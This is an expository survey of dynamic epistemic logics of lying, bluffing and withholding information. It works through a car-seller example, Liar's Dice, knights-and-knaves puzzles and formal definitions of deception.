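Deleting states also cannot create false beliefs in agents who have none. If every state has an arrow to itself, every remaining state still has one after the deletion, so the agents still have only true beliefs.

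### Deleting arrows instead

In 1997 Gerbrandy and Groeneveld proposed an operator that keeps all the states and deletes only the arrows that lead to states where φ is false. If someone announces s in the car model, the arrows to w1 and w4 disappear. The state w1 is still there, and from it the buyer's arrows now lead to w2 and w3, where the car is sound. B_b s is therefore true at w1, and the buyer has a false belief. Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2018), in *True Lies*, call this a believed announcement, because the hearers accept φ whether or not it is true. *On the Logic of Lying* splits it into two operators. If [say φ]ψ means that ψ is true after the arrows are deleted, then

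- [truth φ]ψ is φ → [say φ]ψ,
- [lie φ]ψ is ¬φ → [say φ]ψ.

This redefinition of [truth φ] changes nothing, because deleting arrows makes the same formulas true as deleting states wherever φ is true. The speaker in this logic is an outside observer, not one of the agents. Her beliefs are always true, so whatever she believes to be false is false, and a lie is a false announcement.

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give axioms that describe the effect of a lie without mentioning arrows:

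- [lie φ]p ↔ (¬φ → p), for any atom p
- [lie φ]¬ψ ↔ (¬φ → ¬[lie φ]ψ)
- [lie φ](ψ ∧ χ) ↔ ([lie φ]ψ ∧ [lie φ]χ)
- [lie φ]B_b ψ ↔ (¬φ → B_b [truth φ]ψ)

According to the axiom for atoms, a lie leaves the facts as they were. The last axiom has "lie" on the left and "truth" on the right because the hearer reasons as if the speaker were telling the truth. After a lie that φ, he believes ψ if he already believed that ψ would be true after a true announcement of φ.

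For example, s is false at w1, so [lie s]B_b s is true there if B_b [truth s]s is. The atom axiom for true announcements, which has φ in place of ¬φ, turns [truth s]s into s → s. This is true everywhere, so the buyer comes to believe that the car is sound. Similarly, he comes to believe that the engine is new only if B_b(s → g) is true. It is not, because s → g is false at w3, where the car is sound and the engine is old, so the lie about the car does not give him a belief about the engine.

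These are called reduction axioms because applying them repeatedly removes every announcement operator from a formula. Any formula about the effects of a lie is therefore equivalent to a longer formula about what agents believe before the lie, and one can check the longer formula in the original model without building a new one.

The belief axiom for true announcements is [truth φ]B_b ψ ↔ (φ → B_b [truth φ]ψ). Together with the one for lies, it gives

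[say φ]B_b ψ ↔ B_b [truth φ]ψ.

The axiom for lies applies if φ is false, and the axiom for true announcements applies if φ is true. Both lead to B_b [truth φ]ψ, so the hearer comes to believe the same thing whether or not the speaker lied.

### A liar inside the model

Treating the seller as an outside observer causes trouble, because she is also an agent with arrows of her own. A public announcement of s deletes every arrow to a state where s is false, and at w1 her only arrow leads to w1. She is left with no arrows, so she believes her own lie, along with every other statement. This happens to every liar who is among the hearers. Putting ⊥ for ψ in the last equivalence gives

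[say φ]B_b ⊥ ↔ B_b ¬φ,

which means that a hearer ends up believing a contradiction exactly when he already believed ¬φ. A liar believes ¬φ by definition.

Van Ditmarsch developed agent announcement logic, in which one agent speaks to another and both are in the model. When a announces φ, she keeps all her arrows. The other agents lose their arrows to states where B_a φ is false, because they assume that she believes what she says. The arrows change in the same way whether she is truthful, lying or bluffing, and these cases differ only in what she must believe beforehand. So [lie_a φ]ψ is true at a state if B_a ¬φ is false there or if ψ is true there after the change.

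The next table compares the two kinds of announcement of s at w1.

| At w1 | Before | After a public announcement | After the seller's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's arrows lead to | w1 | no state | w1 |
| Buyer's arrows lead to | w2, w3, w4 | w2, w3 | w2, w3 |
| Seller believes | ¬s | everything | ¬s |
| Buyer believes | neither s nor ¬s | s | s |

The seller's announcement reduces the buyer's possible states from three to two. The buyer now believes s (B_b s), while the seller still believes ¬s (B_a ¬s). The belief arrows in the new model are exactly those between the primed states w1′ to w4′, so the seller has achieved what she intended.

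At w2 and w3 the seller believes s, so the buyer now also believes that she does, and thinks she was honest. He believes s at both states too, so he believes that she believes that he believes it, and so on without end. The buyer thinks they agree about the car, but the seller knows that he believes s and that he is wrong.

Deleting the buyer's arrows but not the seller's requires two axioms for belief after a lie:

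- [lie_a φ]B_b ψ ↔ (B_a ¬φ → B_b [truth_a φ]ψ)
- [lie_a φ]B_a ψ ↔ (B_a ¬φ → B_a [lie_a φ]ψ)

The hearer reasons as if he had heard the truth, while the speaker knows she has lied. The second axiom, which covers the speaker's reasoning, depends on introspection. If she believes ¬φ, she also believes ¬φ at every state she considers possible, so her announcement is a lie at all of them.

Van Ditmarsch wants a lie about a fact to turn a state where B_a ¬φ is true into one where B_b φ and B_a ¬φ are both true. As a single formula, a successful lie is

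B_a ¬φ ∧ [lie_a φ](B_b φ ∧ B_a ¬φ).

The first part is necessary because [lie_a φ]ψ is true for every ψ if the speaker does not believe ¬φ. When φ is s, the formula is true at w1. It is also true if the hearer ends up believing a contradiction, because he then believes everything, including φ. Adding ¬B_b ¬φ inside the brackets excludes that case.

Success also depends on the hearer's opinion of the speaker. An announcement of φ convinces him only that she believes φ. Suppose a different buyer considers it possible that the car is sound and possible that it is not, and thinks that the seller believes it is sound in either case. When she says "the car is sound", he loses no arrows and still has no opinion about the car. Her lie about herself succeeds, because he believes that she believes the car is sound, but her lie about the car does not. This cannot happen in the original car model, because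 the buyer there believes that she knows whether the car is sound.

Not every formal theory of belief can represent a liar yet. *Hypergraph Semantics for Doxastic Logics* (2025) models false beliefs with directed hypergraphs, whose edges can connect more than two points, instead of Kripke models. It leaves lying agents for future research and gives the example of voters who lie about their preferences to influence how others vote.

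### Credulous, sceptical and revising hearers

In the film *The Invention of Lying*, nobody lies until a man called Mark tells his bank that he has $800 in his account. The screen shows $300, but the clerk concludes that the computer is wrong and pays him $800. Van Ditmarsch contrasts the film with the Grimm fairy tale his paper is named after, in which a crab chases a hare and nothing is believable. He assumes that people normally believe what they are told, since most statements are honest and detecting lies takes effort. He distinguishes three kinds of hearer to handle the difficult case, in which the hearer already believes the opposite.

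A credulous hearer accepts everything, even if his beliefs become inconsistent. Suppose the seller at w1 says "the engine is new and the car is not sound", or g ∧ ¬s, which is true and which she believes. The buyer believes that a car with a new engine is always sound, and his arrows lead only to w2, w3 and w4, where g ∧ ¬s is false and the seller knows that it is false. If he is credulous, he therefore loses all three arrows and believes both that the car is sound and that it is not. No later announcement can make his beliefs consistent again, because announcements only delete arrows.

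A true statement can do more damage than a lie if the hearer already believes the opposite, because it can make the hearer's beliefs inconsistent. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues use the case of an agent who wrongly believes p and then learns ¬p to show that an announcement can turn a KD45 model into one that is no longer KD45, so their logic of public lying does not assume that beliefs are consistent. In that logic, [say φ]B_b ⊥ is equivalent to B_b ¬φ, which means that hearing φ leads b to believe a contradiction exactly when b already believed ¬φ. They think this vindicates Hannah Arendt, who wrote that constant lying in politics destroys people's sense of what is true and false. The comparison is loose, because Arendt describes cynics who refuse to believe anything, while the agent in the logic believes everything.

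A sceptical hearer rejects a statement that contradicts his beliefs. When told φ, he deletes arrows as a credulous hearer does if he considers at least one state possible where the speaker believes φ. Otherwise he keeps all his arrows. The sceptical buyer therefore ignores the seller's statement that g ∧ ¬s and still has no opinion about the car. A sceptical hearer might explain a statement he rejects by thinking that the speaker is mistaken, bluffing or lying, but this buyer believes that the seller knows the facts. At w2, w3 and w4, the states he considers possible, she believes that g ∧ ¬s is false, so he believes that she lied, although she told the truth.

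A revising hearer accepts the statement and gives up any beliefs that conflict with it. Arrows alone do not contain enough information for this, because they only separate the states he considers possible from those he does not. Plausibility models instead rank the states, and an agent believes what is true at the most plausible ones. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) gives an example in which Alice believes ¬p and Bob tells her p. An ordinary update leaves her believing both p and ¬p, while an update of the plausibility ranking replaces her belief in ¬p with a belief in p.

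In the car model, the buyer could rank w2, w3 and w4 equally and place w1 below them, which leaves his beliefs the same as before. A simple revision rule moves all states where the speaker believes φ above the others and keeps the existing order within each group. When the seller says "g and not s", w1 moves to the top. The buyer now correctly believes that the engine is new and the car is not sound, and he has given up his prejudice.

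If she then changes her mind and says "the car is sound", w2 and w3 move above w1, and he believes her again. Mark's listeners in the film likewise believe each statement in turn when he states a fact, denies it and then states it again. A credulous hearer in the formal sense would have believed every proposition from the first contradiction onwards.

The results of revision can depend on how the speaker divides up what she says. After "g and not s" followed by "s", the buyer no longer believes that the engine is new, since it is new at w2 but old at w3. Nothing in her second statement was about the engine. Suppose instead that she says "g", then "not s", then "s". His ranking changes as follows:

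| Statement | Buyer's ranking, most plausible first | He believes |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | w2, w3 and w4 equally, then w1 | if g, then s |
| "g" | w2, then w1, then w3 and w4 equally | g and s |
| "not s" | w1, w4, w2, w3 | g and not s |
| "s" | w2, w3, w1, w4 | g and s |

This time he keeps his belief about the engine. A checker can compute all these changes, but only after someone has ranked every state for the buyer, including the ones he initially rules out. The original table left out this ranking, and the results can change with the ranking or the revision rule.

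Ranking does not help if a statement is itself a contradiction, because there is no state to move to the top. Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch (2026), in *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency*, instead use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every other statement. Their logic has three truth values, 1, ½ and 0, and a statement holds if its value is 1 or ½. A statement with the value ½ holds together with its negation, while unrelated statements can still fail. They apply this logic to lies, mistakes and other unreliable behaviour, and aim to represent contradictions that arise and are later resolved. One intended application is distributed databases that tolerate local inconsistencies. To represent recovery from such errors, they need updates that change facts as well as beliefs.

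### Lies about what the hearer believes

So far the seller has lied about the car. People can also lie about beliefs, which, unlike the facts about a car, can change when someone talks about them. Suppose it is not raining in Seville, and someone says "You don't know that it is raining in Seville!" Van Ditmarsch reads this as p ∧ ¬B_b p, "it is raining and you don't believe it". This is a Moore sentence, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore, who noticed that it is odd to say "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did".

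At w1 the seller can tell the same kind of lie by saying "the car is sound, and you don't believe it", or s ∧ ¬B_b s. She believes this sentence at w2 and w3, where the car is sound and the buyer has no opinion. His arrows to those states stay and his arrow to w4 disappears, so he now falsely believes that the car is sound. But he cannot believe the whole sentence, because he would then believe s and also believe that he does not believe s. By positive introspection he would also believe that he believes s, so his beliefs would be inconsistent.

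The formula for a successful lie therefore fails here, because it requires B_b φ to hold afterwards. Van Ditmarsch keeps the same rule for deleting arrows, but does not require the hearer to go on believing φ when φ is about beliefs. A better test of success would be whether the hearer believes that φ *was* true just before the speaker said it. These formulas have no operator for the past, so they cannot express this directly.

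The riddle about Anne and Bill's consecutive numbers, 2 and 3, is based on the same effect. If both are honest, the conversation goes as follows:

- Anne says that she does not know Bill's number. If she had 0, she would know that he has 1, so Bill can rule out that she has 0.
- Bill says that he does not know Anne's number. If he had 1, he would now know that she has 2, so Anne can rule out that he has 1.
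- Anne says that she knows Bill's number, which must be 3.
- Bill says that he knows Anne's number. If she had 4, she would still be hesitating between 3 and 5, so she must have 2.

Now suppose Anne lies in her first statement by claiming to know Bill's number. Bill thinks she has 2 or 4, and in neither case could she know his number, so he does not believe her. Anne could not have predicted this. For all she knew, Bill had 1, and then he would have believed her and wrongly concluded that she had 0. This illustrates why van Ditmarsch does not require a lie to be believable.

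In the version where Bill falsely claims to know Anne's number, he learns something from her mistaken reply that she knows his. If she had 4, she would think that he has 3 or 5, and in neither case could he know her number. A sceptical Anne would then have ignored his claim and would still not know his number. So Bill can conclude that she has 2, and he now knows her number, as he had falsely claimed.

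This last step would not work if Bill thought that Anne was credulous. After his lie, a credulous Anne with 4 would consider no states possible. She would then believe everything, including that she knows his number. She could announce this as sincerely as an Anne with 2, so Bill would learn nothing from the announcement.

### Lies that become true

Bill's lie became true because of what Anne said next. Ågotnes and colleagues study lies that become true simply because someone tells them. They return to the outside speaker and sort sentences by what happens to their truth value when she announces them:

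| Name | Formula that must be valid | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | φ → [say φ]φ | p |
| Self-refuting | φ → [say φ]¬φ | p ∧ ¬B_b p |
| True lie | ¬φ → [say φ]φ | p ∨ B_b p |
| Impossible lie | ¬φ → [say φ]¬φ | p |

Simple facts appear twice because announcing them does not change them. With s in place of p, the true lie in the table is "the car is sound or you believe it is". This is false at w1, because the car is not sound and the buyer has no opinion. If someone announces it, the buyer loses his arrow to w4, where it is also false. His remaining arrows lead to w2 and w3, where the car is sound, so he now believes it is. This belief makes the sentence true, even though the car is still not sound.

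The argument works for any hearer b with introspective beliefs. If p ∨ B_b p is false, b does not believe p, and by introspection he does not believe it at any state he considers possible. The disjunction can therefore be true at such a state only if p is. Deleting the arrows to states where the disjunction is false leaves him only states where p is true, so B_b p becomes true.

"You believe the car is sound" (B_b s) is also a true lie, but only because it makes the buyer's beliefs inconsistent. If he does not believe s, then by introspection he believes that he doesn't, so the announcement contradicts his beliefs. He loses all his arrows and believes everything, including s. Ågotnes and colleagues therefore look mainly at *believable* true lies, which the hearer considers possible beforehand. For a single hearer with KD45 beliefs, they give a test that decides from a sentence's form alone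 whether it is a believable true lie.

The lie "the car is sound or you believe it is" becomes true only because the buyer knows what he does and doesn't believe. Without this introspection, when arrows can run in any way, the only true lies are sentences that are never false, as Ågotnes and colleagues prove. Suppose φ is a true lie, so that announcing it makes it true whenever it is false. At a state with no arrows, an announcement has nothing to delete and cannot change whether φ is true, so φ must already be true there. If a state's arrows all lead to states without arrows, φ is true at all of those, so an announcement again deletes nothing, and φ must be true at that state too. The same argument extends to longer chains of arrows. Any formula depends only on chains up to some fixed length, so φ is true everywhere.

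A sentence that is a true lie can become false if it is announced when it is already true. An example is "either the car is sound and you are unsure about it, or it is not sound and you believe it is". This sentence is false at w1, where the car is not sound and the buyer is unsure. After someone announces it there, the buyer believes that the car is sound, which makes the sentence true. At w2, where the car is sound and the buyer is unsure, the sentence is already true, and the same announcement makes it false by removing his doubt. Ågotnes and colleagues use this example, with an extra clause for hearers whose beliefs are inconsistent, to show that a true lie need not be a successful sentence.

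They also ask what happens when someone keeps repeating the same sentence, and conjecture a list of all the patterns of truth and falsity that a sentence can be guaranteed to follow. Yamada shows that the list is wrong and corrects it. Yamada has also published a version of the work in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. If a sentence is guaranteed to stay true the first time someone truthfully announces it, it stays true however often she repeats it. However, for every number k, there is a sentence that is guaranteed to become true when someone tells it as a lie and to remain true through k announcements, but not through one more. No sentence is guaranteed to become true and then false again, although the conjecture included such patterns.

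Any pattern of truth values can occur when a sentence is repeated in a particular situation, though not every pattern can be guaranteed for all situations. Ågotnes and colleagues construct a model with infinitely many states in which repeating one sentence makes it alternate between true and false forever, while the agents' beliefs stay consistent. This cannot happen in a finite model, because each announcement either deletes at least one arrow or leaves the model unchanged, and once an announcement changes nothing, repeating it changes nothing either. The truth value must therefore settle after at most as many announcements as there are arrows, which is sixteen in the car model.

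Some lies come true because people act on them. In a story that Ågotnes and colleagues adapt from the Chinese legend of the Butterfly Lovers, Yingtai and Shanbo would each go to a party only if the other did, and neither plans to go. Their friend Mei lies to each of them privately, telling Yingtai that Shanbo is coming and Shanbo that Yingtai is coming. Each believes her and decides to go, so both lies come true.

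Modelling this takes more than deleting arrows, because the lies are private and the facts change. Shanbo must not notice what Mei tells Yingtai. An action model represents this by listing the events that might be taking place, with arrows for what each agent thinks is happening. While Mei lies to Yingtai, Yingtai thinks she is hearing the truth and Shanbo thinks nothing is going on. Changing the facts requires an assignment, an operation that gives an atom a new truth value. Here it sets "Yingtai is going" to the truth value of "Yingtai believes that Shanbo is going", and then does the same for Shanbo, with the names swapped. At the end both are going, and each expects the other to be surprised.

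The formalism does not capture why such a lie comes true. In another Chinese story, the general Sun Bin carved "Pang Juan dies under this tree" into a tree at the site of an ambush. His enemy Pang Juan lit a torch to read the words, the light was the signal to attack, and he died there. One can write this as a false announcement followed by an assignment that makes it true. But Pang Juan would have died whatever the carving said, because the torch gave him away. Ågotnes and colleagues concede that their formula describes the outcome without explaining it, and that an explanation would need a logic that also represents who acts and why.

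## Bluffing in games and hearers who expect lies

The hearers discussed so far assume that the speaker believes what she says, unless this contradicts their own beliefs. In a game like poker nobody assumes this, because a player may say whatever helps her win. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues study a simple version of Liar's Dice, played with a coin instead of dice. They first calculate how often a player should lie and then use a program to check what the players believe.

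### Liar's Dice with a coin

Player a bets on heads, player b bets on tails, and each stakes one euro. Player a tosses the coin and looks at it without letting b see. She then says "heads" or "tails".

- If she says "tails", she loses her euro to b, whatever the coin shows, and the game ends.
- If she says "heads", she adds a second euro, and b must either pass or challenge.
- If b passes, a wins one euro from him, and he never sees the coin.
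- If b challenges, he adds a second euro and both look at the coin. Player a wins two euros if it shows heads and loses two if it shows tails.

The next table gives a's average winnings per round, in euros. Whatever she wins, b loses.

| Player a's strategy | b always passes | b always challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Always say "heads" | 1 | 0 |
| Say what the coin shows | 0 | 1/2 |
| Say the opposite | 0 | −3/2 |
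| Always say "tails" | −1 | −1 |

For example, if a is honest and b always challenges, a wins two euros on heads and loses one on tails, for an average gain of half a euro. The last two strategies are worse for a than always saying "heads", whatever b does, so a can ignore them.

Neither player can safely stick to one strategy. If a always says "heads", b should always challenge. But then a should switch to being honest, b should respond by passing, and a should go back to always saying "heads". So both players have to mix their strategies at random.

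Suppose that with probability p, a says "heads" whatever the coin shows, and otherwise she is honest. She earns p on average if b passes and (1 − p)/2 if he challenges. If these differ, b can choose the one that is worse for her, so she makes them equal, which gives p = 1/3. By the same reasoning, b passes with probability 1/3 and challenges with probability 2/3. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Player a then says "heads" whenever the coin shows heads and also on a third of the tails, and she wins 1/3 of a euro per round on average.

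Van Ditmarsch and colleagues say that honesty would earn her only 1/6 against this opponent. By their own table, it would earn her 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as lying. Honesty costs her money only if b notices it, because he can then pass whenever she says "heads" and reduce her average to 0. So she profits from b's suspicion that she might be lying, even in rounds where she tells the truth. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues also say that b can expect to catch her lying in a sixth of all rounds. She does lie in a sixth of rounds, but he challenges only two thirds of the time, so he catches her in a ninth.

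In another version, player a is not allowed to look at the coin. Her best strategy is always to say "heads", b always challenges, and on average neither player wins. Under van Ditmarsch's definition, her "heads" is a bluff because she has no belief about the coin. In the original game she has seen the coin, so what players call a bluff is a lie under the same definition.

### What the program checks

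For the logical analysis, van Ditmarsch and colleagues use DEMO, a model checker for formulas about knowledge and belief. One of them, Floor Sietsma, had extended it to handle actions that change facts or sums of money. Let h mean "the coin shows heads". After the toss there are two states, one where h is true and one where it is false. Player a can tell them apart, but player b cannot.

Player a's bid is difficult to represent. If it were an ordinary announcement, b would believe it, even though b knows that a may be lying. The model therefore represents the bid only as a change in the stakes. When a says "heads", a euro moves from her purse to the table, and nothing else happens.

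A check in DEMO then shows that b does not know how the coin landed, that he knows he doesn't know, and that the model is still S5, so nobody has a false belief. Suppose both players start with five euros, the coin lands tails and a says "heads". If b passes, a ends with six euros and b with four, and b still doesn't know how the coin landed. If b challenges, a ends with three euros and b with seven, and b knows that a lied.

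Van Ditmarsch and colleagues conclude that lying in games does not cause false beliefs. They attribute this to the protocol, or rule of conduct, that each side expects the other to follow. In public life people expect others to tell the truth, while players expect each other to say whatever improves their winnings. This explanation is plausible, but the program, DEMO, doesn't test it. Moving a euro cannot change what b believes about the coin, so DEMO would have given the same answer however gullible the opponent was.

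The model also leaves out something b should learn. If the coin shows heads, a would lose a euro by saying "tails" and win at least one by saying "heads". If b understands this, he can infer from "tails" that the coin shows tails, but in the program he still doesn't know this.

Hearing "heads" should affect b too, though only by changing the probabilities he assigns. In equilibrium, a says "heads" in 2/3 of rounds, and the coin shows heads in 1/2. After hearing "heads", b should therefore raise his probability of heads from 1/2 to (1/2)/(2/3) = 3/4. When a is lying, this makes him more confident of something false, although he doesn't fully believe it. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues concede that their logic is too crude to show this and suggest adding probabilities. Those would still have to come from game theory, because the logic cannot derive the equilibrium.

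When the probability is 3/4, b loses one euro on average if he challenges and exactly one euro if he passes, so he has no reason to prefer either. Player a can therefore win with a lie that b never believes.

### Whether a false bid is a lie

Suppose a sees tails and says "heads". B_a ¬h is true, so this is a lie under van Ditmarsch's condition. B_b h is false afterwards, so it is not a successful lie, and it does not meet any other definition that requires the hearer to believe the statement.

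The definition by Sakama, Caminada and Herzig also requires that a intends b to believe h (I_a B_b h). Van Ditmarsch and colleagues say that a does intend this, though she probably doesn't expect it to happen. The bid would then be an ordinary lie that fails. But they also say that lying isn't really lying when one is supposed to do it.

In BIC the answer depends on where a's intention arrows lead. She wants b to pass, which he may do because he believes her or because he is unsure and afraid of losing more. I_a B_b h is true if her arrows lead only to states where he believes her, and false if they also lead to states where he is unsure. The payoffs suggest that they lead to both, because she wins one euro either way.

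When the coin shows heads and she bids honestly, she wins one euro if b passes and two if he challenges, so she hopes he will think she is lying. She is like the speaker in Augustine who says something true so that the hearer will think it false. Her true bid therefore does not count as intentional sincere communication in BIC.

One could also treat a bid as a move, like pushing chips across a table, rather than as a statement. C_ab h would then be false, and no definition of lying would apply. The DEMO model treats bids this way, although van Ditmarsch and colleagues say that false bids are lies by Augustine's definition.

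### Hearers who reason about the speaker's type

A better model of b would include his reasoning about what a would say in each situation. The Russian university handout *Динамическая эпистемическая логика для «Рыцарей» и «Лжецов»* (2017) summarises a logic that Fenrong Liu and Yanjing Wang developed for such reasoning in 2013. In this logic every speaker has a type, which specifies what must be true before she can say φ.

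| Type | Condition for saying φ |
|---|---|
| Truth-teller | φ |
| Liar | ¬φ |
| Bluffer | none |
| Subjective truth-teller | K_a φ |
| Subjective liar | K_a ¬φ |
| Cautious liar | K_a ¬φ, and a knows that not everyone knows ¬φ |

This bluffer can say anything, including what she believes. In van Ditmarsch's sense, a speaker bluffs only if she has no belief either way about what she says. The cautious liar avoids lies that everyone would see through.

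Each state records the agents' types as well as the facts. When a says φ, the update deletes every state where her type would not allow her to say it. Suppose the buyer has no idea whether the car is sound or whether the seller is a truth-teller, a liar or a bluffer. He considers six states possible. When she says "the car is sound", two of them disappear:

| Seller's type | Car is sound | Car is not sound |
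|---|---|---|
| Truth-teller | remains | disappears |
| Liar | disappears | remains |
| Bluffer | remains | remains |

After the speaker says that the car is sound, the hearer still doesn't know whether it is, but he now knows that it isn't if she is a liar. If he had known from the start that she was a liar, he would have learned from her lie that the car isn't sound.

Unlike a false announcement in Plaza's logic, a lie here never deletes the actual state, because the seller's statement always meets the condition for her own type. If the buyer considered that state possible before, he still does, and he acquires no false beliefs about the car. The seller can deceive him about the car only if he already has a false belief about her type.

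The same approach works for Liar's Dice. One could add a type for a sensible player a, who can say "heads" in either state but "tails" only if ¬h holds. When she says "heads", b still considers both states possible, and when she says "tails", he learns that the coin shows tails. He never forms a false belief, as van Ditmarsch and colleagues concluded, but here that is because he knows her strategy. A beginner who takes her for a truth-teller would believe a false bid. The conclusion of van Ditmarsch and colleagues therefore holds for players who understand each other, but not for every lie told in a game.

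### Getting the truth out of a liar

The logician Raymond Smullyan popularized puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. In one from the handout, a visitor meets three islanders, each either a truth-teller or a liar. The first says the second is a liar, the second says the third is a liar, and the third says the other two are both liars. There are eight possible combinations.

- The first statement leaves the four combinations where the first and second islanders differ in type. If the first is a truth-teller, the second is a liar, and if the first is a liar, the second is not.
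- In the same way, the second statement requires the second and third islanders to differ. This leaves two combinations, one where only the second is a truth-teller and one where only the second is a liar.
- The third statement is false in both, because the first two islanders differ. So the third islander is a liar, and only the second tells the truth.

A hearer who can ask questions can sometimes learn the truth from a liar. If the buyer knows that the seller always lies, he can ask whether the car is sound and believe the opposite of her answer. If he knows only that she either always lies or always tells the truth, a direct question is useless. But he can ask, "If I asked you whether the car is sound, would you say yes?" In either case, she will answer yes if the car is sound and no if it isn't.

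| Seller | Car | Answer to the direct question | Answer to the nested question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-teller | sound | yes | yes |
| Truth-teller | not sound | no | no |
| Liar | sound | no | yes |
| Liar | not sound | yes | no |

In the third row, the liar would answer the direct question with "no", so the true answer to the nested question is also "no". She lies about that too and says "yes". The answer to the nested question is "yes" exactly when the car is sound, so the buyer learns whether it is sound without learning her type. Liu and Wang's logic can express the question as the formula [?_a s]⟨!_a s⟩⊤, "if someone asks you about s, you can say s".

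The trick fails with a bluffer, who can answer either way whatever the facts. George Boolos included a bluffer in The Hardest Logic Puzzle Ever, which he published in 1996. The puzzle has three gods: one always tells the truth, one always lies, and the bluffer answers at random. A questioner has to identify them with three yes-no questions, but they answer in words he cannot translate.

A solver who ignores the translation problem can start by asking god B the nested question about whether A is the random god. If B says yes, either A or B is random, so C is not. If B says no, either B is random or the answer is correct, so A is not random. Either way, the solver has found a god who isn't random, and two nested questions to that god then identify all three. *A Model Checker for the Hardest Logic Puzzle Ever* (m4lvin, 2016) implements Liu and Wang's logic and verifies a published solution by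 Brian and Landon Rabern.

*A logical treatment of noise* (2022) extends the puzzle to any number of gods and proves that it is solvable exactly when fewer than half of them are random. In that case, the questioner can ask every god each nested question and accept the majority's answer. If half or more are random, their answers might happen to match those the other gods would give if some of the random gods had swapped places with them, and the questioner could not tell the two situations apart. The number of liars makes no difference, because a liar who is consistent and knows the facts is as useful as a truth-teller.

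These solutions also require the gods to know each other's types. Suppose each god knows only its own type. In one situation, A is the liar and B is random, and in another, their roles are swapped. C is the truth-teller in both and cannot tell the two situations apart, so C gives the same answers. A and B, when random, might each happen to give the same answers they would give as the liar. The same series of answers can therefore fit both situations, so no number of questions is certain to solve the puzzle.

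Even a hearer who knows he is dealing with a deceiver can be wrong about how the deceiver will act. In *The Surprise Deception Paradox*, Icard analyses a story about Smullyan, whose brother told him on the morning of 1 April 1925 that he would deceive him that day. Smullyan waited all day for a trick, and apparently nothing happened. Because he expected to be deceived, it seems that he wasn't. But he expected his brother to do something, and his brother deceived him by doing nothing.

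## Withholding information

Smullyan's brother deceived him by doing nothing. People who keep quiet usually have a narrower aim, which is to stop someone from learning a particular fact. Sakama and colleagues call this withholding information and define it as

WI_ab(σ) = ¬C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ ∧ I_a ¬B_b σ.

A speaker a withholds information σ from a hearer b, written WI_ab(σ), when she believes σ, does not communicate it to him, and intends him not to believe it. In the paper's example, a job applicant who has a criminal record does not tell the employer. If r means "the applicant has a criminal record", she believes r and intends the employer not to believe it, so WI_ab(r) is true. If she leaves it out because she assumes he has read her file, she has no such intention and is not withholding information. The formula covers only her beliefs, communication and intentions, so it can be true even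 if the employer has already found out.

The intention in this formula is weak. The applicant doesn't have to want the employer to think her record is clean. Sakama and Caminada (2010), in *The Many Faces of Deception*, used a stronger version, which Heidenreich reviews. With σ as the withheld sentence, it is

¬C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ ∧ I_a B_b ¬σ.

Here the speaker wants the hearer to believe the opposite of what she believes. Suppose the seller at w1 does not tell the buyer that the car is not sound. If her intention arrow leads to w1′, where the buyer believes the car is sound, both formulas are true. If the arrow leads back to w1, where he has no opinion, she is content to leave him in doubt, and only the weaker formula is true.

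Carson, whom Sakama and colleagues follow here, says that someone who withholds information merely fails to offer it, while someone who conceals it does something to hide it. An applicant who shreds the letters from the court is concealing her record. Icard (2019), in *Lying, Deception and Strategic Omission*, reports a similar distinction from the philosopher Don Fallis, who says that concealing information causes the other person to be deceived, while withholding it only leaves him uninformed.

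BIC cannot express this difference because its only action is communicating. If both applicants say nothing, WI_ab(r) is true of both. Expressing concealment would require another operator, such as H_a φ, "a attempts to bring it about that φ", which Heidenreich describes. One could then write concealment as B_a σ ∧ H_a ¬B_b σ, but this formula distinguishes the two applicants only if keeping quiet does not itself count as an attempt.

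### Why every lie also withholds something

Sakama and colleagues prove that a speaker who lies about σ also withholds ¬σ:

LIE_ab(σ) → WI_ab(¬σ).

Each part of WI_ab(¬σ) follows from a part of the lie.

- C_ab σ implies ¬C_ab ¬σ, because nobody in BIC communicates a contradiction.
- B_a ¬σ is already part of the definition of a lie.
- I_a B_b σ implies I_a ¬B_b ¬σ. Anyone who believes σ does not believe ¬σ, and agents in BIC intend whatever follows logically from what they intend.

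So when the seller at w1 says that the car is sound, she also withholds the fact that it isn't. This is trivially true of liars, since nobody can assert a sentence and disclose its opposite at the same time. It looks surprising only because Sakama and colleagues introduce withholding as simply remaining silent, and their formula does not require silence. The condition ¬C_ab σ also holds when the speaker talks about the weather or says the opposite of σ.

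The theorem is therefore an artefact of how the formula is written. It fails in Sakama's framework of logic programs, where a speaker withholds information if she reaches her goal by leaving out things she knows, without adding anything. A liar adds at least one statement, so no lie counts as withholding. Adding ¬C_ab ¬σ to the formula for WI gives the same result in BIC, because the speaker then communicates neither σ nor its negation.

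Sakama and colleagues think agents should withhold information rather than lie if either would achieve their purpose, and that an agent caught withholding it can perhaps still be trusted not to lie. But they also prove that every liar withholds information, so the advice about trust makes sense only for agents who withhold without lying.

The theorem also doesn't cover the crime boss, who intends only to hide what he believes. For such cases, Sakama and colleagues mention a variant of withholding that replaces I_a ¬B_b σ with I_a ¬B_b B_a σ. By the same reasoning as before, a lie about truthfulness implies this variant for ¬σ.

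Whether withholding information can itself be lying is more controversial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some writers, including the psychologist Paul Ekman, count withholding information with intent to deceive as a lie. Carson disagrees in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, because he thinks every lie requires an insincere statement. Withholding alone is not lying in BIC either, since LIE contains C_ab σ.

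Ordinary speakers seem to count some cases of withholding information as lying. Icard describes experiments by Alex Wiegmann and colleagues in which participants thought a speaker who avoided a disclosure had lied if he changed the subject, but not if he left out a relevant part of the truth. WI can be true of both speakers, but LIE is true of neither if they say nothing they believe to be false.

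### Nobody in BIC is completely silent

In BIC, every speaker communicates every logical truth, so nobody can withhold one. Suppose a logic teacher knows that a long formula is a tautology and keeps this from her students until after the exam. According to BIC, she has already communicated the formula to them, and they believe it.

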